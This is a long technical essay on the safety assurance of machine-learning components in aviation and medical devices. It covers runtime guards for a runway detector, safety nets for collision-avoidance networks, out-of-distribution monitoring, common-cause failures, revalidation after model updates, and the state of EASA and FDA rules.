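In the keynote paper on software assurance *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) raises the objection that safety engineering needs firm guarantees, which large language models can't give because they are built on statistics. Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the traditional V-shaped development process because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous.

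Taken literally, the objection is too broad. It would also rule out the runway detector, whose requirement is a probability, and the safe systems that engineers routinely build from sensors and valves that fail at random. Shaw replies that randomness in physical parts or inputs differs in kind from the statistical basis of a language model, but she doesn't develop the distinction.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that if all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Demonstrating a billion hours of failure-free operation this way would take about a billion hours of testing. Engineers who understand their software well enough to be 95% confident already that it contains no dangerous faults can expect about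 10*n* more hours after a clean record of *n* hours. They can also build up to the billion hours in stages. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to start, and each year of failure-free service then supports the next.

A neural network may not qualify for this tenfold bonus, because nobody can give good reasons to expect it to be free of faults. The argument for a learned component therefore has to rest almost entirely on its test record, which is a bigger problem than the component being probabilistic.

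### Guarding the model instead of trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby propose designing the system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the learned part. A guard, also called a runtime monitor, checks the model's output during operation and overrides it when a check fails. If the guard is conventional software, engineers can assure it by conventional means. Their simplest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is leaving, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI does.

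A self-driving car is much harder to guard. Conventional software can verify that a planned path avoids every pedestrian on the car's internal map. But a neural network draws that map, and if it missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path straight through her. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. Applied to the runway detector, six of them would look roughly like this:

| Arrangement | On the runway detector | Verdict |
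|---|---|---|
| No guard | The network's corners go straight to the guidance system | Not assured |
| The guard uses the network's own output | Software checks that the flight path leads to the corners the network found | Not assured, since wrong corners mislead the guard too |
| The guard has a second network | Software checks the path against another network's corners | Not assured, since either network may be wrong |
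| Two networks feed one shared estimate | The guard checks the path against the combined corners | Weakly assured |
| The guard is conventional and has its own sensors | Software compares the corners with satellite navigation and terrain data | Assured, if the guard covers the hazards |
| Two networks and a conventional guard | As above, with a second network to catch problems earlier | Assured, and the guard has to step in less often |

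Some companies already work this way. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including one who designs driver-assistance systems to fail at most once in 100 million hours. They found four ways of establishing trust in systems that involve generative AI, two of which are statistical trust and trust through containment. The interviews are evidence of what practitioners do, but they don't measure whether containment prevents accidents.

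### Checking the runway detector's answer

A landing system has two advantages over a car: the runway's coordinates are recorded before the flight, and other instruments measure the aircraft's position. A guard can therefore calculate the aircraft's position from the runway corners the network detects and compare it with the position measured without a neural network.

From 3,000 metres away, the near edge of a runway 45 metres wide should span about 13.3 pixels (887 × 45 / 3,000) in an image from a camera with the 887-pixel focal length of the LARD 2.0 images. If the network places the two near corners two pixels too far apart, the edge spans 15.3 pixels and the runway appears to be about 2,610 metres away. Satellite navigation is normally accurate to within tens of metres, so comparing its distance with the network's makes the 390-metre error easy to detect. The same comparison would show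 if the network had identified a parallel runway instead. The height implied by the corners can be checked separately. It should match the sum of the distance to the ground, measured by a radio altimeter, and the ground's elevation, taken from a terrain database.

The guard will miss smaller errors. If the network shifts all four corners two pixels sideways, and the aircraft's heading is known, the computed position moves by only about 7 metres. A guard that tolerates 30 metres of disagreement would accept that. But the team can calculate which errors the guard will accept and ask whether they are dangerous. The calculation depends on geometry and the accuracy of the other instruments, so it holds for any network, including one with an unknown pretraining history.

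When the positions disagree, the guard can detect that one of them is wrong but not which. The system could switch to a radio landing beam, hand control to the pilots or abandon the approach. Each option takes time, so the guard has to act while the aircraft is still high enough.

Handing over to the pilots is also a weaker fallback than it sounds. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the Kegworth crash of 1989, in which the crew of a Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine. Smoke in the cabin misled them because they relied on their knowledge of the airflow in earlier versions of the aircraft. They kept to their diagnosis although several instruments showed that the other engine was faulty.

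False alarms also disrupt operations. If the guard needlessly ended one approach in 200, an airline with 1,000 landings a day would abandon five a day. Nuclear plants handle the same problem with layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in when conditions drift towards the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, and the limitation system makes shutdowns rare. A second runway network could act as the limitation system for landings. If it disagreed with the first at 4,000 metres, the aircraft could switch to the radio beam early and avoid a sudden climb near the ground.

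Extra sources of information help only if the system combines them well. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensors had detected her for 5.6 seconds. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path.

### Safety nets for neural networks

For some components, a team can correct every error a neural network makes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for simplified versions of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. The correct advice comes from a table that would need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, but current flight computers have about half a gigabyte. A neural network can store nearly the same information in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

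The team from the German Aerospace Center trained networks on the whole table and then tested them on every entry. It stored each input that produced a wrong answer, with the right answer, in a smaller table called a safety net. In flight, the system would check the safety net first and use the network only if it found nothing there.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
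| Inputs tested | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the safety net | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems fit into current flight computers and agree with the original table on every tested input. Training and testing on the same data is legitimate here because the networks only have to reproduce a known table and never receive an input outside it. The quality of the network also doesn't affect safety, since a worse network just needs a larger safety net. In the study's earlier experiments, the vertical networks typically needed the smaller share of corrections, yet the finished vertical system needs the larger share. A few poor networks could have pulled the average down, but Christensen and colleagues don't discuss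 the discrepancy.

The guarantee has limits, which they discuss. The table covers only certain points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. The horizontal table has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, which would put them 9° apart if evenly spaced. Between those values, the advice depends on the rounding, whereas the original tables were interpolated. For an earlier safety net, agreement was proved across continuous regions, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The simplified horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. With the full range of speeds, each part of the table would have about 1.2 billion entries. Finally, agreement with the table is evidence of safe advice only if the table is right.

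None of this transfers to the runway detector. The number of possible greyscale images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about 2.5 million digits, and no table could hold the correct runway corners for each image. An airline uses only a short list of runways, so the team could still borrow part of the idea by testing the detector at each one and switching it off where it fails. That would remove known failures, but it would not guarantee how the detector performs at the same runway under different sky conditions.

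### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A guard can also examine what goes into the network. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the data a model was trained on, so that the system can stop relying on the model before it makes a mistake. (It can also reveal slow drift over months of service.)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys detection methods and distinguishes three situations that tend to be grouped together as "out-of-distribution". A runway with non-standard markings is outside the runway detector's operational design domain (ODD). Low sun on a wet runway is inside the ODD, but the training photographs barely cover it. The network may also have failed to learn a type of runway that the photographs cover well. A monitor that measures distance from the training data can respond to the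 first two situations, but it is likely to miss the third because those images resemble the training data.

Some methods, which the survey calls filters, use signals from within the network, such as the confidence of its answer. They are cheap, but networks are often confident about images unlike any they have learned from. Wrappers are separate models placed around the network. A typical wrapper takes the features *z* of a new image and computes their Mahalanobis distance from the training images, whose features have mean μ and covariance Σ:

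$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The monitor raises an alarm when *d* exceeds a threshold. Other wrappers try to reconstruct the image and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning.

The survey cites one comparison in which no scoring method tested was best across all data sets and models, and another in which 20 detection methods generally got worse when the training labels contained errors. Images that differ greatly from the training data are much easier to detect than those that differ slightly, but the slight differences may matter more in images of a runway. Few studies report how fast their methods run, and even fewer report the worst-case running time, which aircraft designers need to know.

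Hodge and colleagues also object to papers that equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but a monitor may still raise an alarm. Such alarms could easily make a monitor for the runway detector unusable. A false-alarm rate of 5% per image would produce about 40 alarms on an 800-image approach. The team could require ten alarms in a row, but neighbouring images look alike, so false alarms will also come in runs.

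Even a good monitor misses many failures. Suppose unfamiliar conditions cause 60% of the detector's failures and the monitor catches 95% of those. It removes 57% of all failures, which is useful but leaves 43%. A perfect monitor would still leave the 40% that happen on familiar-looking images.

### What is unfamiliar to a pretrained model?

The small-network detector was trained on one set of images, so "unlike the training data" has a clear meaning. For the backbone detector, the team has to choose which data to count as training data, and neither obvious choice works well.

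Suppose the 200,000 runway photographs contain no snow. If the monitor compares new images with those photographs, it will reject snowy runways, even if the backbone's broad pretraining lets the detector handle them well. The airline then loses much of the benefit of using a pretrained model. The monitor could compare new images with the pretraining data instead, but the team may not have that data. Even if it does, a collection as large as DINOv3's 1,689 million images probably contains snow, fog, night and almost everything else, so hardly any image would count as unfamiliar. But training on holiday photographs of snow doesn't necessarily teach a backbone to locate the corners of a snow-covered runway.

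Pretraining also makes monitors harder to test. Researchers usually test a monitor on images from outside the training set, but Hodge and colleagues point out that a foundation model's pretraining data may have included those images, in which case the results are little evidence of how the monitor handles new ones. The survey cites work in which CLIP recognised images of unfamiliar classes with over 90% accuracy, even when they closely resembled the familiar ones. However, CLIP received the names of the unfamiliar classes, and nobody can name a condition they didn't anticipate. Fine-tuning may weaken detection further.

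A third reference set, the landing approaches on which the team verified the detector, seems more useful for a safety case. The bound on the detector's failure rate applies to conditions like those, regardless of where the network's abilities came from. The monitor would then look for conditions the team hadn't tested, using image features and measurements such as sun angle, visibility and runway surface. The problem of slight differences remains, but the team owns the data and can inspect it.

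The monitor should preferably not take its features from the detector's backbone. If the backbone maps a strip of wet motorway to the features of an ordinary runway, the head will output four corners and the monitor will detect nothing unusual.

### Two channels with one cause

Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the system fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, the joint rate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that defeats both at once, such as a pretrained backbone they have in common. The joint rate becomes

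$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 10%, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. The shared cause makes the pair a hundred times worse than simple multiplication would suggest, and the first term accounts for over 99% of the total. Making each channel ten times better would improve the pair only tenfold, to about one in 100,000, and adding a third channel with the same backbone would barely help.

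The cross-check in the runway example has the same weakness. If 10% of the misleading camera positions came from a wrong runway coordinate that both sources used, the off-course rate would be about one in 100,000 instead of one in ten million.

To bring the pair's failure rate back to two in a million, β has to fall to about 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared by the other. At one failure per 1,000 demands, that means three million demands, which is as many as it takes to demonstrate a joint rate of one in a million directly. Bloomfield and Rushby also conclude, more generally, that testing can't feasibly validate independence and that there is no strong reason to believe in it, since some situations are hard for every channel. They don't dispute that diverse systems are usually more reliable than single ones, but it is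 hard to show how much more reliable a particular pair is.

Besides sharing a backbone, two learned channels may have labels from the same people, with the same mistake about displaced thresholds. The two networks in the Runway Sign Classifier shared a list of conditions that left out night.

Even conventional channels can share a misunderstanding that comes from a single sentence. Shaw retells an example from Nancy Leveson, in which a chemical reactor's computer had to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged after a fault. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought of settings such as the catalyst valve's position. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the computer left it open, and the reactor overheated. A second team given the same sentence could have written a program that also left the valve open.

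Channels based on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radio beam, are therefore more convincing than two networks processing the same image. The team still has to look for anything the channels share, starting with power supplies, databases and the requirements document.

### Guards for text

A guard can check a landing path by comparing a distance in metres against a tolerance. To check a free-text summary, it would have to judge whether the summary means the same as the notices, however the assistant phrases it. Only another language model can judge this for any wording, and that model would also need a guard.

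Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the difficulty to the lack of a world model, a description of the relevant facts that a guard can test statements against. They argued in 2024 that language models produce text without one, though they allowed that something like it may emerge in training. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a guard still needs a description that engineers can inspect, whatever the model has learned. Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about outputs that an independent tool can check, such as schedules or program code, because it doesn't matter how the AI produced them.

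A general-purpose model is harder still to guard, since its hazards depend on what people use it for. Developers often speak of putting "guardrails" around such models. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) asks whether this idea is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Engineers in the process industries, for instance, use layers of protection and state which hazard each layer controls, how often it fails and what it shares with the others, none of which the word "guardrail" specifies.

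The notices assistant could have four layers of protection against an omitted closure. It accepts only notices in the standard format, and conventional software checks their closure codes against the assistant's records. If that check raises an alarm, the crew reads the original notice. Finally, at an airport with a control tower, a controller who knows about the closure won't clear the aircraft to land. The crew is the least predictable layer, because people who supervise automation tend to either ignore it or trust it completely. After 500 correct summaries, few pilots will reread the notices unprompted.

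A simple guard such as the code check can reduce the amount of testing the assistant needs. If the check catches 99% of omitted closures, the assistant can omit a closure in one briefing in 1,000 and still keep undetected omissions to one briefing in 100,000. Showing that the assistant meets this limit takes about 3,000 correct summaries instead of 300,000, or 250 hours of grading instead of 14 years. This calculation doesn't cover misstated times.

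The team can also measure the guard without waiting for the assistant to fail, by drawing 300 closure notices at random from past years. If all of them carry the right code, the upper bound on the share that the check would miss is 1%.

That figure applies to the assistant's omissions only if the assistant is no more likely to omit an oddly coded closure than any other. It may well be more likely to, because an official who files a closure under the wrong code may also word it strangely. If half of the omitted closures were oddly coded, the check would catch only the other half, and a crew would receive a summary with an undetected omission in one briefing in 2,000.

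## What must be checked again when the model or its use changes?

When a model or its use changes, the team has to recheck every claim whose evidence depended on what changed. Engineers identify those claims through change impact analysis. This analysis saves less work for a component built on a foundation model than for conventional software, because most of the evidence depends on a single set of weights.

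### From a change to the claims it affects

The team starts with the changed item, such as a data set, a prompt or a file of weights, and lists the evidence that relied on it. It then traces that evidence to the claims it supports in the assurance case. For each claim, the team either gathers the evidence again or explains why the old evidence still holds. It also has to consider whether the change creates a hazard that no existing claim covers.

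For example, the runway team might discover that its labels for one airport are wrong. If that airport is in the verification data, the network hasn't changed, so the team only has to correct the labels and regrade the results from that airport. If the airport is in the training data, the team has to retrain the network, and any test result from the old network may not hold for the new one.

Software can do this tracing if the assurance case is stored as a graph. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao links each piece of evidence to a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it describes. When a file changes, a program follows the links and rechecks only the claims that depend on it. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) reviews several other methods, including one for a machine-learning template and one that relies on people to remove false alarms.

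These tools can follow only the links that somebody recorded. If an update makes the satellite navigation use the same runway database as the camera system, the two sources are no longer independent. The tools will not detect this unless somebody linked the independence claim to the database.

Zhao's method sometimes calculates new evidence instead of repeating a test. In one example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and its developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The method calculates a weighted average of 92%. That figure is correct for the collection but not necessarily for the chatbot's answers. If half of the users' questions concerned the new documents, the documents behind the answers would average 87.5% accuracy.

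### Five changes

| Change | Example | What the team has to repeat | What it can usually keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier weights | The notices assistant moves to the supplier's next model | Choice of prompt; all tests of summaries; calibration of any automated judge | Hazard analysis; requirements; lists of the closures in the test notices |
| New fine-tuning run | The backbone detector learns from 5,000 extra photographs of snowy runways | Data checks on the new photographs; final test; robustness tests | Data checks on the old photographs |
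| Edited prompt or retrieval source | A new instruction about snow, or a corrected airport database | All tests of summaries after a prompt edit; only the affected briefings after a database correction | Evidence about the model's origin |
| Numerical compression | The detector's parameters go from 16 bits to 8 | Comparison with the uncompressed network; tests on the flight computer | Data checks; training record |
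| Wider ODD | The airline adds night landings | Hazard analysis; data coverage; tests at night | Daytime test results |

New weights can also invalidate evidence that seems unrelated to the model. Test notices issued after the old model's training may be in the new model's training data. The code check that catches omitted closures still works, but the new model may omit oddly coded closures more often than the old one.

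Editing the prompt changes the model's input for every briefing, while correcting the airport database changes it only for briefings whose retrieved facts have changed. Software can list the affected test briefings. The old results still count for the others because the model receives exactly the same input as before.

Widening the ODD doesn't change the model, so the daytime results remain valid for daytime, but they don't support a claim about all landings. If the detector failed on one daytime approach in 20,000 but one night approach in 1,000, and a fifth of landings were at night, its overall failure rate would be about one in 4,200. Showing that it meets the original limit at night takes about 60,000 more night approaches without a failure.

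### Why a small change can have distant effects

An engineer who edits one function in a conventional program can find the code that calls it. In a neural network, largely the same parameters process every input. Suppose one step of fine-tuning uses a photograph *x* of a snowy runway, with a learning rate η. The step changes the parameters θ by −η∇*L*(*x*). If *f* is the predicted horizontal position of one corner, its value for any other photograph *x*′ changes by approximately

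$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta f(x') \cdot \nabla_\theta L(x)$$

This is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and ordinary training does not guarantee that. A sunlit concrete runway may share features with a snowy one, such as bright surfaces and faint edges, so a correction for snow can move the predicted corners on concrete. Fine-tuning repeats such steps thousands of times. If the backbone is frozen, only the head changes, but the head still processes every image.

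Editing a prompt changes no parameters, but the model processes the whole prompt when it writes each word, so one instruction can help with some notices and hurt with others, as in the *Knots* study. Compression slightly alters nearly all the parameters, and the answers that change first are those that were already close calls.

### The same average with different failures

An update can introduce dangerous failures without changing the average score. Suppose the old version of a model gets 9,900 of 10,000 test cases right, and an update fixes 50 of its 100 failures but causes 50 new ones. Accuracy stays at 99.0%. A paired comparison, which runs both versions on the same cases, shows what happened:

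| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

Researchers call the 50 cases in the top right cell negative flips. People can read those answers and judge how serious the errors are. If the old failures concerned taxiway lights and the new ones concern closed runways, the update has made the assistant more dangerous.

Pairing also measures the net change more precisely, because cases with the same result in both versions add no noise. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is √100/10,000, or 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for two separate samples of 10,000 cases. But McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for paired results, compares only the number of fixed failures with the number of new ones, so it shows no difference when there are 50 of each. The team therefore needs a separate limit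 on new failures, and a stricter one for the dangerous kinds.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. They made each model always choose its likeliest next word, so random sampling didn't cause the flips. Some of their results:

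| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (3%) |

Many of the lost multiple-choice answers had probably been right by chance. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and Llama 3 got only 32% of the questions right. If it picked an option at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, about 230 of its 951 correct answers were luck, and a new version would lose most of those. Luck is a less likely explanation for the mathematics results, because those questions aren't multiple-choice. An assistant that is nearly always right should have far fewer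 negative flips, but the experiment shows that a nearly unchanged score is poor evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict negative flips from signals such as the new model's confidence. No signal was best for every task and update. They then sent the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three examples they report, a small programming test where it repaired five of 17 negative flips. Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that train the new model partly to imitate the old one. With either approach, the team still has to test the new version.

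A paired comparison can let the team reuse some of the old version's test record, because

$$P(\text{new fails}) \le P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{new fails, old succeeds})$$

Suppose the old runway detector has completed 120,000 independent approaches without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at one in 40,000. The team runs the new version on 120,000 recorded approaches, and a person checks only the approaches where the two versions disagree. If none of these is a new failure, the rate of new failures is also at most one in 40,000, and the two bounds add up to the limit of one in 20,000. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the sum has at least 90%.) An airline with 1,000 landings a day would record enough approaches in four months. This works only if the old detector's bound is below the limit. If the old detector had completed only 60,000 approaches without a failure, its bound would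 already equal the limit, and the new version could not be allowed any new failures.

### Frozen copies and hosted models

A frozen local model changes only when the team changes it, and a fingerprint of the file can confirm it is still the version the team tested. A hosted model runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can change its weights, compression, hidden instructions or filters. In a discussion paper on generative AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists updates by an outside foundation model developer among the ways a medical device can change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

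The notices team could watch for such updates by sending the hosted model the same 300 notices every day. The team would have a 95% chance of noticing an update on the first day if it affected 1% of answers, but only a 3% chance if it affected one in 10,000. The team would also have fewer ways to investigate a hosted model. Sheng and Lu studied only open models because the signals they use require internal values that hosted models don't expose.

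A supplier can also retire a model. If it gives six months' notice, the team would need about 28 people to grade the 300,000 summaries required to test a replacement directly. With the code check, one person could grade the required 3,000 summaries in about six weeks. Once the old model is gone, the team can't return to it if the replacement fails. A frozen copy is therefore much safer for a critical component, although the team then has to run the model itself and accept its known faults.

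### Monitoring in the field

Conditions can change even when the model doesn't, so the team has to keep collecting evidence after release. A runtime monitor protects the current flight, while field monitoring detects trends over many flights. For the runway detector, the team could track how often the camera and satellite positions disagree at each airport and in each type of weather.

Several methods use such data to keep the assurance case up to date. For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues link each claim to a measured indicator with an alert threshold, and compare every new version with the previous one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) marks in advance the claims that depend on monitoring or future evidence, so that the review starts with them after a change or a persistent alarm. Programs repeat the checks that need few resources,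 and people handle the claims where an error would matter most. In DNV's *AssuranceOps*, the team updates the case with every release and whenever monitoring reveals a problem. DNV, which publishes a recommended practice for assuring AI systems, describes the approach but reports no trial of it.

In Zhao's example, a monitoring service checks 1,000 of the chatbot's live answers and finds that factual errors have risen from 2% to 5%. A rate of 3% or more alerts the engineers, and a rate above 4% automatically restores the previous version. Even if the true rate had stayed at 2%, about one in 50 samples of this size would trigger the alert by chance. Zhao suggests that users had begun asking about topics that the documents barely covered. The previous version would probably have the same gap, so restoring it might not help.

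Monitoring of this kind is too slow for rare failures. If the notices assistant were at its limit of one faulty briefing in 100,000, a daily sample of 1,000 briefings would include a faulty one about every 100 days. If the rate rose tenfold, the team would still see only one about every ten days. Alarms from the code check give a better early warning. If the assistant omits a closure in one briefing in 1,000, then at 1,000 briefings a day the check will raise about 30 alarms a month. If that number doubled, the team would notice within weeks, while the check was still catching most of the omissions.

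### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan lets a medical device manufacturer get certain future changes authorised in advance. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their effects. FDA staff explain that changes consistent with an authorised plan need no further application. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that the plan doesn't permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

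Only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

One of the few published examples is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. Version 2 combines the original network with a vision transformer that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 44.6% of the patients who had the disease, up from 41.0% with the earlier version, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%.

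The versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published percentages imply that the new version was right on eight of them and the old version on two. The study reports a McNemar test with a *p*-value of 1.00, but that test appears to compare how many patients each version flagged (63 for both) rather than how often each was right. The plan also required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure. That margin would allow an update that missed almost 10 more of every 100 patients with the disease. The runway detector would need a margin thousands of times smaller.

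Fibresolve's transformer learned from the manufacturer's own scans, so the study doesn't show how a plan would work for a foundation model. The consultancy Innolitics' report *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026) found only two FDA summaries that use the term "foundation model", both for Aidoc tools that flag urgent findings in scans. Neither tool has an authorised plan, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for the first and *K253578 BriefCase-Triage*, an unofficial copy of the record for the second. Other devices may use foundation models even though their summaries don't use the term, and some of them may have plans.

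A manufacturer can describe its own next fine-tuning run in advance, including the data, tests and limits, but it can't do this for a supplier's next model. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* mentions supplier updates, but it is a discussion paper that sets no policy and is open for comment until 19 October 2026. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for strong monitoring afterwards. That exchange is reasonable for errors frequent enough to show up quickly and mild enough to correct later. It would be a poor one for the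 notices assistant, because the first sign of a problem could be a crew landing on a closed runway.

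## What do regulators and standards accept?

Regulators accept narrow trained networks in roles where an error does limited harm. No rule or standard in the table provides a complete route to approval for a foundation model in a highly critical component. The aviation and medical documents that cover generative models are still drafts or discussion papers.

| Rule or standard | Is it binding? | Models it covers | Status in early October 2026 |
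|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Not yet | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Proposal; comments closed in March |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | No | Also reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and language models | Draft; comments closed in August |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | No, but regulators could recognise it | Machine learning at levels C and D | Draft; publication planned for the end of 2026 |
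| US aviation roadmap | No | Models that stay fixed in service come first | First version, 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Machine learning in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | AI in general | Published in 2024; successor in draft |
| FDA's discussion paper | No | Generative AI in medical devices | Open for comment until 19 October |
| EU AI Act | Yes | AI systems, with separate duties for general-purpose models | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

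### EASA's two drafts

EASA describes its November 2025 proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal applies to AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels measure how much authority the AI has and are separate from assurance levels A to E, which measure how much harm a failure could do.

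According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA's first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will later extend it to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrid AI and generative AI. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026 that would fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. On 10 September, AVweb reported that the second proposal was still to come and that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first.

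The small-network detector is clearly within the scope of NPA 2025-07. So is the generated-data detector, since it also learns from labelled images, but its developers would have to justify using generated ones. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that training, validation and test data must accurately represent real operating conditions. The backbone detector's position is less clear. The proposal includes unsupervised learning, and DINO backbones learn without labels. But EASA would have to count self-supervised pretraining as unsupervised learning and accept a pretraining run that the applicant didn't control.

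The notices assistant is out of scope for now, because the proposal leaves both hybrid and generative systems for later. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides from November 2025, seems to class large language models as hybrid AI, which mixes machine learning with explicit logic. The label is odd, because a language model learns from data, but the assistant is out of scope under either label.

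Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper adds to its scope reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that large language models are now in scope too, but that applicants could use off-the-shelf ones only under "strict criticality limits" and after careful performance evaluation.

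The essay doesn't give those limits as assurance levels, but they are unlikely to be looser than the cap EASA applies to trained networks, which excludes levels A and B. The notices assistant's eligibility would then depend on the safety assessment. If the assessment assigned it level B because a misleading summary could lead a crew to a closed runway, the assistant could not be approved, however many correct summaries it produced. The developers would have to change the system around it, for instance by showing crews the original text of every closure notice, and then argue for a lower level.

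Issue 03 also proposes a way to lower the requirements for some components. Certification traditionally considers only the harm a failure could cause. Under the proposed "net safety benefit", a system shown to make operations safer overall could move down one assurance level if an EASA board agreed. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* notes that this would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. The runway team might claim the benefit at small airports without a radio landing beam. But accidents on such approaches are rare, so the team would need a lot of data to show that the detector prevents them.

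A provision for "shadow operations" looks more immediately useful. It would let a system run in real service to gather data before anyone relies on it. In two months, an airline with 1,000 landings a day could record the 60,000 approaches that the runway detector needs. A test aircraft would take more than eight years. Someone would still have to identify every failure in the airline's recordings.

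### Approval before the rules are final

Developers don't have to wait for the final rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA can base special conditions for a single project on the objectives in its concept paper. These conditions bind the applicant, although the concept paper itself is not binding. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. The UK CAA has also drawn up a special condition because, according to its *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, existing specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning.

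Besides capping assurance levels, EASA initially accepts only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service. It also does not lower the assurance level merely because the network is one part of a larger system. This could affect designs like the Runway Sign Classifier, whose developers argued that two networks at level D can support a function at level C. An applicant with such a design would need to persuade EASA that the argument rests on the networks' independence.

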